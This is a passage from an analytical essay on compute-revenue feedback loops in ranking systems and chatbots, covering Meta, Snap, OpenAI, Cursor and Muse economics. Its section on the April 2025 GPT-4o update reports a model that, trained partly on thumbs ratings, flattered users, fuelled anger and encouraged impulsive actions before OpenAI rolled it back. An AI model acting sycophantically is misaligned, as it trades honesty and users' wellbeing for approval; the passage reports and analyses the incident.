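Alphabet spent more than Meta in total but much less in proportion to its revenue, and it had more cash left afterwards. It also rents computing power to other businesses through Google Cloud, and what they pay doesn't depend on how long people watch YouTube. Comparing Alphabet's capex with its advertising revenue would therefore mix two businesses.

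ByteDance, which owns the Chinese video app Douyin and much of TikTok's global business, would be a particularly useful comparison because short video depends heavily on ranking. But it is private and doesn't publish quarterly accounts. It also runs a chatbot and sells cloud services, so even a reliable figure for its total capex would leave its ranking compute unknown.

Snap's low capex understates how much compute it uses, because it rents most of its computing from Google and Amazon and records the cost as a running expense. Part of Snap's money loop therefore passes through its suppliers. If better ranking earns Snap more money and it buys more computing time from Google, the payment becomes revenue for a competitor in advertising.

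Size gives the larger platforms an advantage even where the loop is weak. Meta's revenue was about 34 times Snap's, so if both spent the same share of revenue on ranking compute, Meta could buy about 34 times as much. Scaling studies and live tests suggest that the elasticity of quality with respect to compute (κ) is between 0.01 and 0.05, which would make Meta's optimiser about 4% to 19% better than Snap's. That difference might be enough to attract many advertisers.

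### Two estimates from Meta's figures

The gain of the money loop is approximately φε, where φ is the percentage rise in ranking compute when revenue rises by 1%. To estimate ε from a large change, one can divide the logarithm of the rise in revenue by the logarithm of the rise in compute:

ε = ln(new revenue ÷ old revenue) / ln(new compute ÷ old compute)

Logarithms are necessary because the percentages are large. A fourfold rise in compute is two doublings, and the formula assumes that each doubling brings the same percentage gain.

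One estimate starts with the 15.7% rise in Facebook conversions that Meta attributed to its new ad models in the second quarter of 2026. Meta has separately reported that the FLOPs used to train GEM, its main ad model, rose fourfold in 12 months. If the fourfold rise caused the whole increase in conversions, and revenue rose by the same percentage, then

ε = ln(1.157) / ln(4) = 0.105

The estimate assumes that this rise in compute produced this rise in conversions. Meta has not said so, and it also credited the rise in conversions to models that analyse users' activity. The estimate also assumes that advertisers pay as much per conversion as before, that a result for Facebook applies to all of Meta's revenue, and that total ranking compute grew as fast as GEM's training compute. The next table changes these assumptions one at a time.

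| Changed assumption | ε |
|---|---|
| None | 0.105 |
| Revenue rises by only half as much as conversions | 0.055 |
| Compute caused only half of the rise in conversions | 0.055 |
| Compute counts only if Meta bought more of it, which leaves a twofold rise | 0.21 |
| Ranking compute as a whole rose by 50% | 0.36 |

The fourth row leaves out the factor of two that came from better utilisation of Meta's processors, because revenue didn't pay for it.

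The other estimate uses the accounts. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, revenue rose by 26% and capex by 80%. If the additional capex caused all of the growth in revenue, then

ε = ln(1.26) / ln(1.80) = 0.39

This estimate looks generous because it attributes the whole 26% to compute, although user growth, a stronger advertising market and new places to show ads also contributed. Better recommendations may have attracted some of the new users, but ranking is unlikely to account for the full 26%.

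### Why neither figure is an upper bound

The true ε could still be higher than 0.39, because capex measures spending on new equipment, while ranking depends on the whole stock of working computers. Suppose a platform starts the year with 100 units of compute and loses 20 to wear and age. If it raises its purchases by 80%, from 30 units a year to 54, it ends the year with 134 units, an increase of 34%. The revenue growth used to estimate an ε of 0.39 would then imply an ε of 0.79.

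Part of Meta's capex in the third quarter of 2026 paid for unfinished data centres and servers that weren't yet running, so it couldn't have affected revenue in that quarter. But newer chips do more calculations per dollar, so the stock of compute can grow faster than the spending on it.

The largest uncertainty is how much of the new compute went to ranking. If Meta gave most of its new servers to other AI projects and ranking compute grew by only 20%, attributing all of the revenue growth to that increase would give an ε of about 1.3. That is above the threshold for self-sustaining growth if the platform spends a fixed share of revenue on ranking compute. But it is very hard to believe that a 20% rise in ranking compute caused the entire 26% rise in revenue.

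The table shows ε for different combinations of these two unknowns.

| Growth in ranking compute | Compute raised revenue by 3% | By 10% | By 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 300% (fourfold) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Only the most extreme combination exceeds 1. An ε of 0.5 is possible if ranking compute grew slowly and still caused a substantial part of Meta's growth, which the accounts can't rule out.

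Scaling studies and live tests give a lower estimate. If κ is 0.03, λ (the response of activity to quality) is 0.25 and μ (the response of revenue per unit of activity) is 0.5, then ε is about 0.02. These values are roughly the middle of the ranges from the earlier evidence, and even the top of every range gives an ε of only 0.07. This estimate also has a weakness, because κ comes mainly from tests of engagement while μ concerns advertising, where better models seem to have larger effects.

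Zuckerberg's claim that the core business lacks compute provides a rough check on the estimate of ε. More ranking compute is profitable only if ε exceeds the share of revenue that the platform already spends on it. Capex was 38% of revenue when he spoke. If a quarter of it went to ranking, that was 9.5% of revenue, and ε had to exceed 0.095 for him to be right. If ε is 0.02, he can be right only if ranking took less than about 5% of Meta's capex. Either the estimate of 0.02 is too low for Meta, or ranking receives a very small part of the spending, or Zuckerberg was too optimistic about what more compute would earn.

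### How compute responds to revenue

The estimates of ε cover only the step from compute to revenue, but the loop gain also depends on φ, the step back from revenue to compute. If Meta keeps a fixed ranking budget whatever it earns, φ is 0 and there is no money loop, however much ranking compute improves revenue. If Meta spends a constant share of revenue on ranking compute, φ is 1. A platform that gives other projects priority might have a φ of 0.5, while one that borrows whenever its prospects improve might have a φ of 2 for a few years.

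| ε | Loop gain with φ = 0.5 | With φ = 1 | With φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, from scaling studies and live tests | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.105, from the rise in conversions | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 0.39, from revenue and capex | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

The data loop would add at most about 0.03 to these figures. At a loop gain of 0.11, the money loop turns an outside improvement of 1% into about 1.12%, and at a gain of 0.78 into about 4.5%. But a φ of 2 can't last, because ranking compute would eventually cost more than the platform earns. Repaying loans also leaves less money for computers later.

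The same accounts cannot be used to estimate both ε and φ, because the two estimates are reciprocals and their product, the loop gain, would be 1 for any company. Capex rose by 80% while revenue rose by 26%, which gives a φ of ln(1.80) / ln(1.26), or about 2.5. Multiplying the unrounded φ by the unrounded ε (about 0.39) gives exactly 1, the threshold for self-sustaining growth. This calculation attributes all the growth in revenue to capex and all the growth in capex to revenue.

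Estimating φ reliably requires a change in revenue unrelated to Meta's AI plans. The closest example is 2022, when total capex rose even though ad revenue fell, but we can infer little about ranking compute from that. Li's comments about the superintelligence group suggest that φ is below 1 for ranking, at least in 2026, because other projects were expected to take most of the new capacity.

A money-loop gain of about 0.02 to 0.2 seems most plausible for a mature platform like Meta. The lower end matches the scaling evidence with φ at 1, and the upper end allows for the possibility that ranking compute grew more slowly than GEM's. This range is a judgement, and an ε of 0.39 or higher would put the gain above 0.2.

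The most important undisclosed figure is the growth of Meta's total ranking compute, including both training and serving. The accounts are consistent with growth of 10% or 300%. The effect of compute on revenue is also uncertain, but it is unlikely to have been much larger than the 26% by which revenue grew. If Meta published its total ranking compute for two dates a year apart, most of the rows in the table of ε values could be ruled out. A year-long holdout in which some users kept the previous year's compute budget would then narrow down the columns.

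## Chatbots that learn from users and sell advertising

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Muse also collect data from their users, and OpenAI has sold advertising in ChatGPT since early 2026. These assistants could therefore have both a data loop and a money loop. But a conversation provides less reliable training data than a feed and costs more to serve.

### What a conversation reveals

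Nearly everything users do in a feed gives the platform a training label. If someone watches a clip for 40 seconds, the platform has directly measured what it wants to increase. A chatbot's developer usually wants correct and helpful answers, but a conversation offers only indirect evidence of those. Someone who leaves after one reply about boiling an egg may have learned how to do it or may have given up. A user may also be satisfied with a confident answer about taxes that is wrong.

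Developers can still learn from users through ratings, retention and conversation logs. Many people never give ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Retention, meaning whether people come back, covers everyone, but it's hard to trace a return visit to one of the dozens of replies a person read that week. Conversation logs can serve as training text, but they contain the model's mistakes, so the developer first has to separate the good replies from the bad, perhaps by looking for places where the user corrected the model or repeated a question.

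OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains where user signals enter ChatGPT's training. After initial training, the model learns from a broad set of ideal answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it generates responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The rewards cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. OpenAI also tests a finished model on a small number of users and looks at ratings and usage patterns before deciding whether to launch it.

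### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

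In its early assessment, OpenAI attributed the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, but OpenAI did not report the ratings' effect separately from that of the other changes.

Before the launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgement, and it released the model because users had responded well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, OpenAI admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term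 satisfaction more weight.

The first half of the data loop had worked, since user data helped train a model that users in the test liked. A video app's owner would probably have kept such a change if it also increased viewing. OpenAI withdrew the model because pleasing users had undermined other goals.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking the launch of models that behave badly, even when A/B results look good. Checks like these slow the feedback loop. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas ByteDance's Monolith system sends new parameters to its live recommender every few minutes.

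### Learning from accepted code

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, gets a signal much closer to a feed's. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a huge record of what programmers accept and reject.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains on this record. In a simplified version, the model earns a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

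0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. Training therefore pushes the model to show nothing when the chance is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before and benefited from having fewer bad ones to ignore.

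This method depends on current users more than on a large archive. Each training step requires users' responses to the current version of the model, so after each change Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data. The cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrive evenly, users make 25 to 33 million per cycle, and a competitor with a tenth of the traffic would need most of a day to collect as many. Cursor would lose this advantage if its users left.

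Accepting code is also more informative than clicking a thumbs-up, because programmers have to work with the code they accept, although they can still miss a bug. Cursor's results are therefore good evidence that usage data can improve a model. They don't give a value for δ, the elasticity of quality with respect to data, because Jain does not report how well the model would have done with fewer users.

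### Conversations as data for ads

Data from an assistant can also improve a different product. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to personalise the content and ads on its apps, starting that December. Someone who asks for help planning a camping weekend has stated an intention that Meta's ranking models would otherwise have to infer from the videos that person watches.

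Such conversations, like the off-site data that Apple's tracking prompt restricted, reveal more about what people want to buy than another hour of scrolling does. An assistant could therefore strengthen Meta's existing data loop even if it earned no money itself. It is unclear how much it would add, since Meta already has a lot of data on most of its users.

OpenAI shows ads to people on ChatGPT's free tier and its Go subscription, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*. The company says that advertisers can't see private conversations and that ads don't influence the chatbot's answers. OpenAI could keep both promises and still use a conversation to choose an ad. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* reports that ads appear when a question shows a clear intention to buy.

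### Who pays for ChatGPT

By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, the vast majority of them on the free tier, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. In early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users and OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users, so about one user in 15 was paying.

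OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. This measure combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage. The figures come from unnamed sources in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, though OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has publicly given a similar number for the end of September.

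| Source of money | Amount | Link with users' attention |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions and usage fees | Roughly $48 billion a year | Indirect for flat fees, closer for fees based on usage |
| Advertising | $2 billion a year at November's rate | Direct |
| Investors | $122 billion raised in March 2026 | Depends on expected future profit |

Advertising therefore brings in about 4% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with 98% of Meta's. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that Friar also said advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $3 billion on Cyber Monday, a major online shopping day, but warned against reading too much into one day.

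At the November rate, OpenAI earns about $1.70 a year in advertising for each weekly user. Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026) reports that Meta's ad revenue was $63.1 billion in the third quarter, which works out to about $69 a year for each daily user. Meta's figure is about 40 times OpenAI's, though it would be somewhat lower if it also counted weekly users.

ChatGPT's advertising reached an annual revenue rate of $100 million in its first two months, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*, and $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

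OpenAI told investors in April that it expected ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). The 2026 forecast looks out of reach, because even if ads had earned at the $1 billion rate from launch until August and at the Cyber Monday rate for the rest of the year, the total would be less than $1.6 billion.

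The longer forecast requires a hundredfold increase on August's rate. About 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried an ad in August, according to Similarweb data cited by Asianet Newsable. Putting one ad in every response would almost quadruple the number of ads. If OpenAI also reached its 2030 target of 2.75 billion weekly users, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, there would be about ten times as many ads as in August. The remaining factor of ten would have to come from higher prices, more ads per response or heavier use.

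Most of the money for training has come from investors. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports on OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron says the Financial Times verified. According to *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs), the accounts show revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent $7.5 billion on providing the service and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, which used up all the revenue before counting the $19.2 billion it spent on research and development.

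OpenAI's losses continued in 2026. In the first quarter it lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue, even excluding costs such as paying employees in shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*.

OpenAI's forecasts imply that it will need more money from investors for years. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* gives expected revenue of $840 billion from 2026 to 2030 and computing costs of $856 billion. Other expenses bring the shortfall to $278 billion. The money raised in March would run out by 2028.

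### When more use leaves less for training

A feed selects from existing posts, and one request can fill a screen with several of them. A chatbot generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires another run of the model. As a rule of thumb, each run takes two arithmetic operations per active parameter.

A hypothetical assistant with 50 billion active parameters would need 50 trillion operations to generate a 500-token answer. By the same rule, a recommender with a billion active parameters would need 2 trillion to process 1,000 past events and choose ten videos, or 0.2 trillion per video. Generating the answer would therefore take 250 times as much compute as choosing one video. The real ratio varies widely with the size of the models and the length of the answer. An agent, which carries out tasks in many steps, can generate thousands of tokens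 for a single request.

When serving costs are high, more use can leave less money for training. Suppose an assistant earns $100, spends $60 on serving its users and puts the remaining $40 into training. That 60% share is close to OpenAI's, which was 57% in 2025. If use then rises by 1%, serving costs rise by 60 cents, and the money left for training falls if revenue rises by less than that.

| Share of revenue that rises with use | Extra revenue | Change in training budget |
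|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | −1.5% |
| 30% | $0.30 | −0.75% |
| 60% | $0.60 | 0% |
| 100% | $1.00 | +1% |

An extra conversation brings in no revenue if the user pays a flat fee or uses a free service without ads. A business customer that pays by the token adds revenue with each request. Advertising covers part of the cost of free use, so it moves a company down the table.

The loop-gain formula assumes that more activity brings in more money for compute. When subscribers pay a flat fee, extra use adds costs but no revenue, so an improvement that makes existing subscribers use a chatbot more can reduce the money available for the next improvement. Better answers can still strengthen the loop by attracting new subscribers or leading people to choose a more expensive plan.

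OpenAI's actions fit this analysis. It limits how much subscribers can use its models, whereas the owner of a video app usually wants people to keep watching. Gupta reports that users of the GPT-6.2 Astra model began reaching their limits 40% faster when OpenAI corrected a billing error in November 2026. In March, OpenAI closed Sora, a video-generating app that cost an estimated $15 million a day to run.

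In December, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue would replace weekly users as the company's main measure of success. He wrote that OpenAI should generally choose revenue if the same spending on compute would bring more users in one region but more future revenue in another. The two goals conflict less often for an engagement platform that earns money from nearly every user.

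### Muse and its serving costs

Muse has the same problem, though its owner, Meta, has far more advertising revenue. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October 2026, and about 25% of them used it on any given day, according to KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026). That is about 2.5 million daily users, fewer than one in a thousand of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day.

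Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, warned investors that month that "expanding its user base will require significant investment" because Muse is so compute-intensive. She expected total serving costs to rise even though Meta aims to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If the cost per user fell tenfold, Meta could serve 25 million people a day for what 2.5 million cost now. Serving 100 million daily users, still under 3% of Meta's total, would cost four times as much.

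Mark Zuckerberg expects Muse to become profitable and eventually earn more per user than Facebook or Instagram. Meta may take a small share of the purchases it arranges, according to The Daily Upside. OpenAI tried selling products inside ChatGPT with a feature called Instant Checkout, but shelved it after six months. A Deutsche Bank analyst forecasts that Muse's 2030 revenue could be anywhere from $2.4 billion to $36 billion.

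Until Muse earns enough to cover its costs, advertising revenue from Instagram will help pay for it. Meta's advertising business can support Muse for some time, although the company's total capital expenditure has already pushed its free cash flow below zero.

### Could cheaper computing restore the loop?

In January 2026, Friar argued that more compute, sooner, would have brought faster growth in users and revenue (Techzine, *OpenAI points to revenue growth to dispel doubts about the company*). OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and its annualised revenue tripled in 2025 to more than $20 billion. The company also moves everyday use of its models to cheaper hardware than it needs for training.

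OpenAI's compute and revenue grew together, but as with Meta's accounts, this doesn't establish that either caused the other. Investors paid for much of the compute, and demand for chatbots was rising anyway.

The evidence on OpenAI's margins conflicts. Its audited accounts show that the cost of providing the service fell from 72% of revenue in 2024 to 57% in 2025. But internal figures described by The Decoder show that the cost of running models quadrupled in 2025 and the adjusted gross margin (gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service) fell from 40% to 33%. OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice when demand exceeded its expectations. The two sets of figures probably classify some costs differently, perhaps including the cost of serving free users.

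OpenAI expects its margin to rise to between 52% and 67%. At 67%, serving users would take a third of revenue, so more use would add to the training budget if revenue grew more than a third as fast as use. The company's forecast cash shortfall has shrunk slightly, from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in September.

Lower prices per token may still lead to higher total costs. Zhang and Zhang, whose preprint also contains the flywheel threshold, argue that cheaper tokens encourage developers to build agents that reason for longer, remember more and use more tools. In their model, demand for compute rises by a larger percentage than the price falls, and industry revenue rises because developers pay for what they use. A company offering a free agent such as Muse would face the extra costs without the extra revenue.

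Advertising can cover some of the cost of free use, but it is still far from covering all of it. Dividing OpenAI's $7.5 billion cost of revenue in 2025 by about 900 million weekly users gives roughly $8 per user, almost five times what ads bring in. Free users probably cost less than this average, since paying customers and developers tend to use the models more heavily. If serving a free user costs $3 a year, ad revenue per user would only have to rise by about 80% to cover it.

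The loop also works only if better models bring in more money, and OpenAI's recent launches had mixed results. Sales surged after GPT-6 launched in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, but annualised revenue stayed flat after GPT-6.2 arrived on 17 November. The November figures cover only two weeks of the new model, and the billing error had made it cheaper to use than OpenAI intended.
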